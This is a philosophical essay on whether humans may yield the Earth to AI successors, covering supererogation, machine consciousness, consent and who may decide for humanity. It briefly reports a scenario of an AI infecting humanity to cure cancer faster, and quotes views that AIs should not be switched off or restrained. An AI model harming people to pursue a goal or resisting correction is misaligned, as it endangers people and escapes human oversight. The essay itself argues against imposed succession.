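Suppose Clara, the successionist who accepts death at 40, does so to free the energy she uses. If she could have given the AI civilisation more energy by paying for solar panels in an empty desert, her death was unnecessary. It was also not supererogatory by Benn's definition, because a smaller sacrifice would have done the AIs more good. If Clara knew about this option, she was like a soldier who sees the steel lid and jumps on the grenade anyway. If she did not, we might admire her courage but wish someone had told her.

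More often, a smaller sacrifice would do nearly as much good. If successors already had 99.99 per cent of all resources, the rest would still make them slightly better off, and Benn's definition does not exclude dying to give it to them. But it would be strange to admire this, just as it would be strange to admire a man who gave up his only home to add one room to a neighbour's forty.

Accepting death for the sake of AIs that do not yet exist is especially hard to justify. Clara will die eventually, and if she has no children, her share of the Earth will then be free for new successors. Dying 50 years early would add only 0.05 per cent to the 100,000 years for which they might use it, and nobody is waiting in the meantime. This argument does not apply to AIs that already exist and face deletion next month, because they cannot wait for her to grow old.

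## Choosing among successors and acting under uncertainty

The humans beside the peaceful AI civilisation have one candidate successor to consider, and good evidence about it. People who wanted to give way in real life might have several candidates and poor evidence about all of them. They could leave the Earth to AI beings a little happier than humans when, for the same sacrifice, they could have left it to far happier ones. They could also leave it to machines that felt nothing. Even if nobody has a duty to give way, people who give way may have a duty to choose their successors well.

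### Two children and one pair of arms

The philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle about choices of this kind in 2017. In the version retold in *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an 'all or nothing' problem*, a building is about to collapse on two children. An onlooker can do nothing, or he can let the building crush his arms and save either one child or both.

A man can save one or both of two children, but he would lose his arms either way. He seems free to do nothing. But if he does help, it seems wrong to save only one child, since he could save the other without losing anything more. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains both verdicts by his prerogative, which protects his interest in keeping his arms, the only protected interest he has at stake. Once he has decided to give up his arms, he has no such interest left to weigh against the second child's life.

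Now suppose he dislikes one of the children. He is willing to lose his arms for the other, but he will not save both. If saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that he ought to save neither. That would be terrible advice, because a child who could have lived would die. Philosophers call this the all-or-nothing problem.

Humans could similarly keep the future, yield it to a mediocre successor, or yield it to a better one, losing the same amount whichever successor they choose. Suppose that a human future is worth 30 on some scale, the mediocre successor's future 50 and the better successor's 100. People may keep the future because they would lose so much by yielding it. But if they are going to yield it anyway, that loss does not explain why they chose the mediocre successor over the better one.

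An onlooker who saves both children saves everyone he would have saved by choosing the worse option, whereas the better successor's members would be different beings from the mediocre one's. This difference does not matter much. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, considers a version in which the onlooker can save either one child or five others. He thinks saving the one would still be wrong, though he admits this is less obvious. It is even less obvious that choosing the mediocre successor is wrong if neither group exists yet, because then nobody would be left to die and nobody could complain.

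The assumption that people lose equally under either successor matters more. A novelist might lose less by leaving the Earth to a moderately happy civilisation that would read her books than to a blissful one that would not. She would then have a personal reason to prefer the less happy successor, and her prerogative to give extra weight to her own interests might permit that choice.

### What a willing person may do

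Horton answers the puzzle by denying that everyone is free to do nothing. A man may stand by if he would not give up his arms for anybody, but if he is willing to give them up for one child, he cannot use their loss as an excuse. He ought to save both children, or at least one if he is not going to save both. Clara, the successionist who would accept death for an AI civilisation, is similarly willing to make the sacrifice. On Horton's view, she ought to choose the best successor available, and she cannot defend a worse choice by pointing out that she could have done nothing.

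This would badly weaken the claim that giving way is optional. As Pummer points out, anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who does so goes beyond duty, and every volunteer who gave way would have been obliged to. Horton can still call the willingness itself admirable, but successionists could reply that only people who refuse to consider leaving have no duty to leave.

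Pummer also doubts that willingness has this effect. A man who is torn may be willing to lose his arms to save the children and also willing to let them die to keep his arms. If he keeps his arms, Horton's view implies that he has done wrong, while a neighbour who keeps his own without ever feeling inclined to give them up has not. Pummer remarks that scrooges presumably do not have less demanding moral duties. Archer made a similar complaint about the Free Help Guy and No Help Nigel.

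Pummer's own solution is to keep both of the original verdicts and reject the step from them to the bad advice. That step relies on the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the first rather than the second. He tests the principle with an example in which you can press one button that saves a hundred children, or a second button that saves the same hundred and also keeps another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, so you may refuse to press either. Pressing the first is wrong, because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. The principle therefore implies that someone who is not going to press the second button ought to let all hundred children die, which Pummer finds absurd.

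He replaces the principle with conditional permissions, which apply to people who have ruled out one of their options. The onlooker ought to save both children or neither, but if he is not going to save both, he may save one or none. Similarly, if there were three possible successors, humans ought to yield to the best or to none. If they were not going to yield to the best, they could yield to the second best or to none. They could yield to the third only if they had ruled out both of the others.

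Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, later found that this 2019 rule can demand too much. They use a case of Frances Kamm's, in which you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You may break the promise to save a stranger's life, even though you would lose your legs, but you may not break it to sit at home. Under the rule, if you are not going to keep the promise, you must save the stranger and lose your legs. The same problem could arise if humans had agreed to help run a power station they share with the AI civilisation, and could break the agreement only for something as generous as leaving it the Earth. If they were going to break the agreement anyway, the rule would oblige them to leave. Muñoz and Pummer avoid this by asking whether a person has a good enough reason to decline each of the options she has not ruled out. Humans who break a small promise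 can still cite everything they would lose by leaving as a reason to stay.

A more recent paper, *Something Is Okay!*, rejects the verdict that it is wrong to save only one child. On this view, people may give others some help without giving all they could, even after they have accepted a considerable sacrifice. Clara could then give way to whichever successor she liked. The view is hard to believe in the case of the building, where the onlooker would have to tell a dying child's parents that he had done enough. It is easier to believe in the case of successors who do not yet exist, since a couple who could have had a happier child by waiting a year do not owe anyone an apology.

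On balance, Pummer's approach suits the answer to successionism best. It lets people keep the Earth, however willing they are to leave it, but doesn't let them hand it over carelessly. His permission to choose the next best option needs care here, though, because it assumes that the next best option is better than nothing. That is true in the building, where both children die if the onlooker saves nobody. But if humans turn down a mediocre successor, they can still give way to a better one later, whereas if they accept it, that decision will probably no longer be theirs. On the figures above, staying is worth 30 if humans stay for good and 100 if they later yield to the better successor. The expected value of staying is therefore higher than the mediocre successor's 50 if the chance of a later, better handover is above about 29 per cent. So the advice that sounded terrible in Horton's case,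 to choose nothing if you will not choose the best, may be right in this one.

### What would make a successor worthy

Dan Faggella, who organised the "Worthy Successor" symposium, defines such a successor as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value", according to Sutner in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*.

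Moral value does not follow from the other three qualities, though the word "subsequently" suggests that it does. The philosopher Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* describes a familiar disaster scenario in which an unconscious AI, ordered to cure cancer, infects all of humanity to find a cure sooner. That AI might well be cleverer than all of us and harder to destroy, but nobody should make even a small sacrifice for it.

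At the symposium, Faggella gave consciousness a larger role. Vox reported that he asked whether AI should take over from humanity as the carrier of consciousness if AI could spread it further and experience kinds of bliss that we cannot imagine. The reporter objected that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This objection counts against assuming that a happier being must be more valuable to us, but not against a conscious successor, whose happiness would be valuable to the successor.

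Faggella's definition also sets only a minimum. A mediocre successor that barely surpassed humanity would qualify, even if people could have made the same sacrifice for a far better one. And a being already more capable than all of humanity, and more likely to survive, may have little use for human farmland. Even if it deserved such a gift, it would be odd for people to die giving it something it did not need.

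*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looks for different qualities in successors: consciousness, separate individuals rather than a hive mind, and art, science, philosophy and curiosity. It notes that even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics to make them more efficiently, but might not care for music. Separate individuals are easier to help than a hive mind because it is hard to count how many beings a hive mind contains, as with Schwitzgebel's merging copies. A love of music matters less to whether successors benefit, because a tone-deaf person can be as happy as anyone.

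In his interview with Faggella, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Joe Carlsmith described the successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, with AI tools that help people think more clearly. This would hardly require humans to give way. If that civilisation would be as good as one without humans, it would be a waste for humans to die to bring about the latter.

A being is worth a sacrifice only if it can benefit, it would gain a good deal from what people give up, and no other being would gain much more for the same loss. Meeting Faggella's criteria shows at most that a being can benefit, and only when he includes consciousness among them.

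### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

Erler worries mainly about successors who are not conscious, meaning that they have no experiences and nothing feels good or bad to them. He was responding to Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They hold that humans have absolute value, and they allow that the successors they propose as insurance against extinction might lack consciousness.

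On some theories, an unconscious being could still have a good life. It might get what it wants, gain knowledge, excel at something or have valuable relationships. Erler thinks that such goods may be worth very little without experience. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of everything we did, even if we became brilliant at chess or the piano. He also imagines a world full of machines like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each making unprecedented advances in its own field of science, morality or culture, with no conscious observer to notice.

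The sleepwalker example is persuasive about our own lives, but that may be because we are used to having experiences and would hate to lose them. Someone who thinks a good life is getting what one wants could say that an AI with unfulfilled wishes is badly off whether or not it feels anything. But a reason to be polite to such a machine is not necessarily a reason to die for it. In Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, a mistake about consciousness would be sad, but humans would lose nothing by it because they would be gone in any case. If humans gave way voluntarily, the same mistake would replace a world full of experience with one that had none.

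Expert opinion does not settle how likely that mistake is. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, which he argues depends on our nature as living organisms. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development but would become more plausible if AI became more like brains or living things. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes this as probably the most developed case of its kind, though the commentary's author had previously thought the view important but poorly motivated.

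Some people who agree with Seth point out that living things are autopoietic (they build and maintain themselves) and that AI systems are not. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis. He also argues that engineers could design a standard AI system to be minimally autopoietic, and describes one. If he is right, a successor's ability to keep itself going, which Faggella prizes, would be easy to build in and would be little evidence of whether it feels anything.

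Impressive behaviour does not settle whether an AI is conscious either. Faggella's own series includes an interview with the philosopher Susan Schneider titled *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*. *Should The Future Be Human?* observes that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing like them, and that it is unclear whether minds built by deep learning would need them. An AI trained on human writing has also been trained on many descriptions of joy, so it could produce one without feeling joy.

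These writers disagree more about what consciousness depends on than about how AI systems are built. Engineers could know every detail of how the peaceful AI civilisation's members work and still not know whether any of them enjoyed the music. The case stipulates credible evidence that they are better off than humans, and in practice that evidence would have to include a reason to think they feel anything.

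### Sacrifices made in error

Suppose that Clara dies to free her share of the Earth for the AI civilisation, and researchers later prove that its members were never conscious. If only conscious beings can benefit, she has helped nobody, like a soldier who throws himself on a grenade that turns out to be a dud.

Most of us would still admire the soldier, because he had every reason to think the grenade was live and was as brave as a man who jumps on a live one. We can give him the same praise while regretting that he died for nothing. Conversely, a man who despises human beings might leave his land to AI successors out of spite, and they might turn out to be conscious and delighted with it. He would then have done a great deal of good but deserve very little credit.

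Whether Clara's act went beyond duty is harder to say. A supererogatory act must do some good, and judged by its results, hers did none. But Benn counts the loss that a person risks even if the loss never happens, and it would be consistent to also count the good that the person was likely to do. On that reading, the soldier's act was supererogatory given his evidence, and Clara's could have been. It seems fair to judge people's choices by the evidence they had, provided nobody takes this to mean that those choices made the world better.

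Clara needed better evidence than the soldier, though, because he had about three seconds to decide and she had years. If he had paused to examine the pin, his comrades might have died. She could have read Seth and his critics, asked what evidence supported the AI civilisation's claims to happiness, and talked to people who disagreed with her. If she did none of this, her sacrifice was careless as well as mistaken, and we should admire it less.

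Admiration can also do harm when people copy what they admire. An army that put up statues to men who died on duds, without mentioning that they were duds, might lose more men the same way. People who honoured Clara would do better to honour her generosity and be frank about what it achieved.

A mistake in the other direction is less serious for the person who makes it. If humans stay because they wrongly believe that the machines feel nothing, conscious beings miss out on a benefit. But if giving way is optional, humans were free to withhold that benefit anyway, and they can change their minds when they learn more, which Clara cannot do.

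### What it is worth to wait

When people can learn more before making an irreversible choice, waiting is often better. Made-up numbers can illustrate how much better. Suppose the successors' future would be worth 100 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not, the chance they are conscious is 0.4, and a human future is worth 30.

If humans stay for good, the result is worth 30. If they yield now, it is worth 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, which averages 40. So if these were the only options, yielding would do more good on average, even though it would probably achieve nothing.

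Now suppose that humans can wait to find out, at a cost of 2. They then yield if the successors are conscious, which is worth 98, and stay if they are not, which is worth 28:

0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 28 = 56.

Waiting is better than yielding now by 16, because it preserves the human future in the six cases out of ten where yielding would have given it up with no benefit. Waiting would still be better if the loss from delay were anything below 18.

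The result does not depend much on the figure of 0.4.

| Chance that the successors are conscious | Yield now | Stay for good | Wait and find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 30 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | 56 |
| 80% | 80 | 30 | 84 |
| 95% | 95 | 30 | 94.5 |

Waiting is best whenever the chance is between about 3 and 93 per cent, so people who disagree widely about machine consciousness could still agree to wait. The case for waiting is stronger if the successors might suffer. If the bad outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, yielding now would be worth 10, while waiting would still be worth 56.

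A loss of 2 from waiting is probably not an underestimate. Successors might use the Earth for 100,000 years, and 2 per cent of that is 2,000 years. But AIs who already exist may be unable to wait.

The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the answer, but the dispute between Seth and his critics gives us reason to doubt this. Suppose waiting reveals the answer with probability r, and that if it does not, humans yield on the same odds as before. Waiting is then worth 38 + 18r, which is more than 40 if r is greater than one in nine, so even a modest chance of an answer is enough to justify waiting.

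It also assumes that humans will still be able to give way afterwards. They might not, for example if the AI civilisation has settled elsewhere and no longer wants the Earth. If waiting were sure to reveal the answer, it would still be better than yielding now unless the chance of losing the option was above 57 per cent. The two weaknesses are more serious together. With a one-in-five chance of learning the answer and a one-in-five chance of losing the option, waiting is worth about 39, slightly less than yielding now.

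Even once the answer is known, bringing about the better outcome may not be a duty. But how much good each option would do still matters for those who are willing to leave. They can stay, yield now, or wait and yield only if somebody would benefit. If waiting requires no greater sacrifice and does much more good on average, yielding now is like saving one child when they could have saved both. Yielding now would then be wrong by Pummer's reasoning, although staying would not be.

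Waiting might even reduce Clara's sacrifice. If she put off her death from 40 to 60, she would keep twenty years of her life and know more about whether the AI civilisation could enjoy her share of the Earth, which it would get only a little later. But a woman who had no children while she waited could no longer have them at 60 if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

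## What a person may offer, and what belongs to others

Clara, the successionist who would accept death at 40, offers the AI civilisation her own life and share of the Earth. The AI researcher who told Vox that he was okay with human extinction was also offering the lives of eight billion other people, whom he had not asked.

### Volunteers and conscripts

When only one member of a group needs to do an unpleasant job, the group can usually pick someone by merit or by lot. But according to Heyd's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the group should not select anyone for a highly risky medical experiment, even by a fair lottery. A member may still volunteer. Heyd thinks she would then clearly go beyond her duty, because she could hardly say afterwards that she had only done what she had to.

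Suppose the experiment kills its subject, Anna, and produces a vaccine. She dies and the same patients recover whether she volunteered or was chosen by lottery. If she was chosen by a fair lottery, in which everyone had the same chance, she could still complain that the others had treated her life as common property. The group would wrong her just as much if it drew lots once, in secret, and never did so again, so the difference between the two cases can't be explained by people's fear of losing the next draw, as a consequentialist might suggest.

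In the same way, a million people who gave up their lives for the peaceful AI civilisation might all be heroes, but choosing a million people by lottery to die for it would be an atrocity.

### Thomson's bystander

In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson agreed until she changed her mind in "Turning the Trolley" (2008). In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) sets out Thomson's new argument and disputes it.

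Thomson gives the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. She holds that anyone who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force it on somebody else. So the bystander may not kill the workman when he could die in the workman's place. But morality does not require him to die for the five either, so he may do nothing. Thomson also rules out tossing a coin between himself and the workman. Shaver (2011) reports in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that Thomson thinks it unfair to give a man an even chance of death for the sake of an optional deed.

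Thomson then removes the third option. If the bystander would not have given his own life, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled to make someone else pay". Even if he would have, he may not assume that the workman is as generous, and the workman has no duty to be. Thomson concludes that the bystander must leave the trolley alone in either case.

Shaver replies that an act can be right even if the person doing it is a hypocrite. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives has no standing to lecture others, but should still blacken another person's toenail if that would save the five. A president who dodged the draft may look shabby introducing conscription, but whether the country needs it does not depend on his past. Shaver adds that a bystander who felt disqualified could hand the switch to someone braver.

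We can't infer much about giving up a life from the toenail case, because people ought to give up a toenail to save five lives but don't have to give up their own life. Shaver therefore considers a rule that you may impose a loss on someone else if you would have had a duty to bear it yourself, but not if bearing it would have been beyond your duty. He doubts this rule too. If you may keep your life because you have a prerogative to give your own interests extra weight, that explains why you may spare yourself but not why you must spare the workman. This is a fair objection to the rule, but the workman hardly needs to rely on your prerogative, since he has his own right not to be killed.

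Kamm thinks Thomson confuses imposing a loss on someone with demanding that he volunteer to accept it. A state may sometimes draft a man who had no duty to enlist. You may give evidence that convicts a thief, although you need not testify against yourself. You may throw a spare life preserver to five drowning strangers instead of one, although you could have kept it if you needed it. You may even put a shield around five workmen in a trolley's path, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else. But Kamm thinks the person in its new path may send it back if he can. He has no duty to volunteer, so he may resist even someone who is doing nothing wrong.

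The philosopher William FitzPatrick offers a weaker idea of equality than Thomson's. He thinks the bystander respects the workman as an equal if he accepts that the workman could have done the same to him. Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, calls this the law of the jungle, because it lets whoever is at the switch kill the other. That description seems harsh when either man might have been at the switch, but it fits AI better, since at most a few thousand people will ever be in a position to build successors, and the rest of humanity never will.

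### What people say when their own life is an option

In a study published in 2011, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser put Thomson's three options to visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. Di Nucci gives their wording and figures in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*. An empty boxcar is rolling towards five people. A stranger is walking along one side track, and Jesse, who controls the switch, has a foot stuck in the other. When asked what Jesse should do, 43 per cent of people chose killing the stranger, 38 per cent chose self-sacrifice, and about 19 per cent chose letting the five die. When the question was about "you" instead of Jesse, the figures were 48, 34 and 18 per cent.

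Huebner and Hauser concluded that most people do not share Thomson's view. Her view is certainly not obvious to people, since the most popular answer was the one she thinks unacceptable.

Di Nucci objects that Thomson wanted the new case to change our minds about the old one, so researchers should ask about both. He asked about both in an online survey of 152 people in December 2011.

| What people considered first | Number of people | Would turn the trolley in the original case |
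|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 67% |
| Three options, including self-sacrifice | 75 | 39% |
| Three options, with a second stranger instead of oneself | 32 | 56% |

People who had just thought about dying themselves were much less willing to kill the workman than people who went straight to the original case. Di Nucci included the second stranger to check that not just any three-way choice would have this effect. This check is the weak part of his evidence, because with groups this small, a difference as large as that between 39 and 56 per cent would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Even a reliable shift in opinion would not show which opinion is right.

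Later experiments in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) found that whether people preferred self-sacrifice to sacrificing a stranger depended on how the victim died. In the study, 122 students in India and the United States rated sacrifices from 1 to 6. When the death was a side effect of turning a switch, the students approved about equally of killing oneself (3.87) and killing a stranger (3.98). When someone's body had to stop the trolley, they preferred jumping off a bridge (3.78) to pushing a stranger off it (3.31).

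The researchers then asked 422 people, most of them in Iran, to rate a wider range of sacrifices from −3 to 3. Self-sacrifice scored 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. These ratings suggest that people don't simply admire those who give up the most, since many parents would rather die than lose a child. Participants presumably rated sacrificing a relative lowest because the relative also had something to lose.

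### A developer who decides for everyone

Imagine that a developer called Victor is about to release AI successors that he expects to replace humanity. He would die along with everyone else, and he is proud of it. Thomson cannot accuse him of demanding a sacrifice from others that he would not make himself. But he is like her generous bystander, who may not assume that the workman is generous too. Victor cannot infer from his own willingness to die that a bus driver in Lagos also agrees to die.

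Thomson's critics give Victor little help. In their examples, someone suffers so that others can escape death or some serious loss. The peaceful AI civilisation is in no danger, and Victor would be killing billions to make happy beings happier. Kamm would not allow every method of saving lives, either. She thinks one may turn the trolley, but not topple a heavy man off a bridge to stop it.

Suppose instead that Victor has already built AIs that will perish unless they get the resources humans use. He might say he is not a mere bystander, because if they died he would have killed them. Kamm recalls a case of Thomson's in which a doctor has caused organ failure in five of his patients and could save them by cutting up a healthy one. He has no more right to do so than any other doctor. Similarly, Victor's responsibility for his AIs may oblige him to give them everything he owns, but it does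 not entitle them to what belongs to other people.

In remarks to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced by Slashdot, Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would not want one. But parents who love their children may leave them their own house, not the neighbours'. Page held that it would be wrong to restrain the rise of digital minds. If Kamm is right that people may sometimes resist even a permissible threat, they may certainly resist Victor.

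Victor might say that if his successors took control but let everyone live, the loss to each person would be about as small as a blackened toenail. That understates what people lose together when they can no longer correct a mistake. It also leaves out that you may blacken a stranger's toenail because five people will die if you don't. Victor remains free to give away his own money and labour, have no children, and offer no resistance himself. His good intentions cannot authorise more than that, though whether a government or a vote could is a separate question.

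### The tigress and the two children

Two tales of the Buddha's previous lives show how giving oneself differs from giving someone else. In Study Buddhism's *The Tigress*, three princes find a tigress too weak from hunger and thirst to look for food. One wonders who would give his life to save hers, and another says that "giving one's body is a daunting task". The third, Mahasattva, feeds himself to her.

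The tigress would otherwise have starved, and the prince gave her only his own life. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Jātakamālā or Garland of Birth Stories* presents the deed as an example of the Buddha's love for all creatures. The prince's death made his family suffer, but his life was not theirs to keep or give. In *The Buddha while in the Causal Stages (of Bodhisattvahood)*, his parents find his scattered bones and weep so bitterly that the prince, now reborn in heaven, comes down to reason with them.

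The other tale is about Prince Vessantara. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Ja 547 Vessantarajātaka*, his people exile him for his extreme generosity, and in exile he gives away his children and then his wife. They later recognise his virtue and call him back to be their king. The story is very popular in Buddhist countries, but according to teaching material from the University of Edinburgh (2026), it makes many Buddhists uncomfortable.

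In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, the king tells the monk Nagasena how Vessantara tied up his son and daughter with jungle rope and gave them to an old Brahman as slaves. The boy, Jali, worked himself free and ran back, but his father tied him up again. Jali then offered to go alone if his father would keep his little sister, and Vessantara refused. The king asks of a man who seeks merit by bringing sorrow on others, "Should he not rather give himself away?"

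Nagasena gives several answers. The children were too young to agree, but "Had they thoroughly understood, they too would have approved." Good deeds often hurt someone, as when a man takes an invalid on a journey and the bullocks pulling the cart suffer. Custom allows a father in debt to pledge or sell his son. The Brahman had asked for the children, so Vessantara could not offer himself instead, just as bringing food does not satisfy someone who asks for water. Vessantara also knew that the Brahman could not keep the children, because their grandfather would buy them back. He had told Jali the price for the boy's own release, a thousand ounces of gold.

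The king should not have been satisfied. A parent can appeal to a child's future approval when acting for the child's own good. A boy who screams at a vaccination will probably be glad of it later. But Vessantara was acting for the Brahman's benefit and his own enlightenment. Anyone could also excuse any harm by saying that the victims would agree if they were wiser. And Jali seems to have understood sacrifice quite well, since he was willing to make one himself and was trying to protect his sister from having to make another.

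Mahanarongchai (2021), in *Vessantara Jataka and Arguments on Human Trafficking*, asks whether the gift of the children was trafficking, and suggests that in the culture of ancient India the prince's wife and son may have been as free to decide as he was. This is hard to believe of the son, because his father had to tie him up twice. The wife's freedom is doubtful too. Nagasena says she consented, but *Calling It What It Is* attributes her quiet compliance to trauma, and mentions that women across Southeast Asia weep for her when the story is read aloud each year.

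Nagasena's best defence of Vessantara is that the children he gave away would come back, because their grandfather would ransom them. If so, Vessantara was lending them, and they could one day decide for themselves whether to forgive him. Parents who offered a child's life to the AI civilisation would not have this defence, because a dead child cannot be ransomed or grow old enough to forgive them.

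Parents hold authority over a child in trust, for the child's benefit, until she can manage her own affairs. A mother may consent to an operation that her daughter needs, and perhaps also to a small burden on her daughter for other people's benefit, such as giving a blood sample for research. But she may not consent to her daughter's death or servitude for the sake of others, however noble the cause and however much the mother herself would suffer.

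This limits all four forms of giving way. Parents may accept death for themselves but not for their children. They may choose to have no more children, but they may not make their six-year-old sterile. If they cede control of their own affairs, their daughter should still get control of hers when she grows up. A pacifist may refuse to defend himself, but he should not stand by while someone takes his daughter away. A daughter may volunteer once she is an adult, if she still wants to.

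### Ending a family line

A person who has no children seldom ends a whole family line. If Clara has a brother with two daughters, her parents' line continues through them, and she ends only the branch that would have begun with her own children. A woman who is the only child of two only children can end her parents' line, but she probably has second cousins who will continue the line of her great-grandparents. Her ancestors from a few thousand years ago are probably the ancestors of everyone alive, so only all of humanity together could end their line.

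Clara's relatives still have something at stake, because her child would have been her mother's grandchild and her nieces' cousin. Her mother may grieve for the grandchild she hoped for, but that hope does not give her a claim on Clara's body. This remains true even if everyone else in the family has declined to have children and only Clara still could, since otherwise she would lose her freedom to decline merely because her cousins had used theirs.

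By the same reasoning, she has no right to end the other branches of her family. She may try to persuade her brother to stop at two daughters, but she may not trick him into it or promise the AI civilisation that her nieces will be childless. Similarly, a husband who wants to give way may decline to father children, since having a child together requires both partners to agree. But he may not stop his wife from leaving him and having children with someone else.

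Clara takes nothing from the grandchildren she will never have, because someone who is never conceived never exists to lose anything. Shiller calls existence "a precondition for a valuable life". A happy grandchild could be grateful to Clara for her existence, but if Clara has no grandchildren, there is nobody to resent her. Successionists can use this argument to defend childless volunteers, but only if they also accept that successors who are never built are not victims of human selfishness.

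The case is different for descendants who will be born. Suppose that Clara's generation permanently cedes control to the AI civilisation and goes on having children. A girl born a week later would otherwise have grown up with a say in how people live, and her parents gave it away along with their own. A defender could say that most of the generation's later children would not have existed without the surrender, but this girl had already been conceived. Having no children would take less from descendants than ceding control, even though it sounds more drastic, because no descendants would have to live with the results.

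### Consent to one's own death

Clara's life is more clearly hers to offer, provided that her consent is valid. The rules for medical experiments are a sensible place to start. They would require her to be a competent adult who understands what she is agreeing to and is not being forced. Understanding is a demanding condition here, because she would need to know whether the successors are likely to be conscious, how much land and energy her death would free, and whether she could do them as much good by giving up less.

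She must also consent to this death, for this purpose. If she signed a successionist manifesto at 25, she did not agree to die at 40. Since she cannot take the decision back, she should have plenty of time to reconsider and be free to withdraw until the last moment. A doctor should also make sure that she is not depressed. Someone who thinks her life is worthless because she is ill may describe her death as a gift when she really wants an escape.

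Some people would say even perfect consent is not enough, because nobody can waive the right to life. John Locke argued that human beings belong to God, so they cannot give anyone else a power over their lives that they do not have themselves. His argument will not persuade people who do not share his theology. But the American Declaration of Independence also calls the right to life unalienable, and many people agree without thinking of God.

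The philosopher Joel Feinberg showed in a 1978 essay on euthanasia that the owner of an inalienable right may still be able to waive it. A woman who invites a guest into her house waives her right to keep him out, but the house is still hers and she can ask him to leave. If she sells the house, she gives up the right altogether. Similarly, Clara might be able to waive her right to life on a particular occasion without being able to give it up altogether. She could then let someone end her life on a day of her choosing, but she could not sign herself over to the AI civilisation to be killed whenever it was convenient.

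Clara may not need to waive her right to life. That right protects people from being killed by others, so nobody would violate it if she brought about her own death. Urmson's soldier did not have to waive anything before he threw himself on the grenade. Clara would have to waive the right only if she asked somebody else to kill her.

Her waiver would mean that she could not complain of being wronged, but it would not oblige anyone to do as she asked. Thomson imagined a healthy man who offers all his organs to save five strangers, and remarked that no reputable surgeon would perform the operation. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, Thomson adds that she would not be proud of her children if they valued their lives so little. Di Nucci takes her to mean that dying for strangers has no moral value, but according to an Oxford University Press summary of the same paper, she calls the bystander's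 self-sacrifice admirable.

Di Nucci's conclusion seems too strong, because it implies there is nothing to admire in a passer-by who drowned saving five children he had never met. Thomson herself could understand dying for one's children, for one's friends, or for people who "stand for things that matter to me". Clara would say that the AI civilisation stands for what matters to her. A surgeon could believe her, accept that her life was hers to give, and still refuse to kill her. The members of the AI civilisation could also refuse. If they are too decent to take human land by force, they may well be unwilling to kill a healthy woman for her share of it.

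## Whether humanity as a whole could make the offer

Successionists usually want more than Clara's life and her share of the Earth, roughly one eight-billionth. When they say that humanity should step aside, they talk as if humanity were a single volunteer who could consider the matter and agree. Philosophers disagree about whether even a small, well-organised group can do more than its duty.

### Groups that do more than they have to

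In 2011, Justin Weinberg asked whether governments can go beyond their duty. They seem to do so when they put on celebrations, give grants to poets and preserve old buildings, since justice doesn't require any of this. But many people think that a government may use force, including the force behind taxes, only to secure justice. On that view, a minister who taxes a bricklayer to pay a poet takes the bricklayer's money without a good enough reason, so the grant is wrong rather than generous. Weinberg recognised that many people would dislike this conclusion, and that giving up the view behind it also causes problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to leave room for a few exceptions, such as a government that throws a block party.

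In the same entry, Heyd doubts even the exceptions, because someone still had to pay for the party. He denies that a government can act out of altruism, since it is an impersonal institution. He also finds it hard to see how one state could sacrifice itself for another.

His point about altruism seems right about a finance ministry but is less convincing about groups whose members know one another. During the Second World War, the people of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, a village in southern France, hid Jewish refugees, and Israel's Holocaust memorial later honoured the villagers as a group. If most of them acted out of compassion and encouraged one another in it, it would be pedantic to insist that the village had no altruistic intention.

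A state can bring about its own end. East Germany's parliament voted in August 1990 to join West Germany, and the country ceased to exist six weeks later. But its citizens went on living, and many welcomed the change. A state has no life apart from its citizens' lives, so when it gives something up, they lose it. Any sacrifice by humanity would likewise fall on particular people, and it matters whether they agreed to it.

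### Whether humanity can decide anything

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and uses those views to pursue its aims reasonably consistently. A company can do this through its board, even if no director personally agrees with every decision. In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins focuses on how a group decides. Its members must be committed to a common procedure whose results direct what they do.

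Humanity does not meet these conditions. Nobody joined it by agreeing to accept its decisions, and it has no procedure for making any. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, and its General Assembly can usually only make recommendations to them. Sutton similarly argued that nobody can prevent succession because no organisation gives humanity a single point of view. If he is right that humanity lacks one, it cannot volunteer to give way either.

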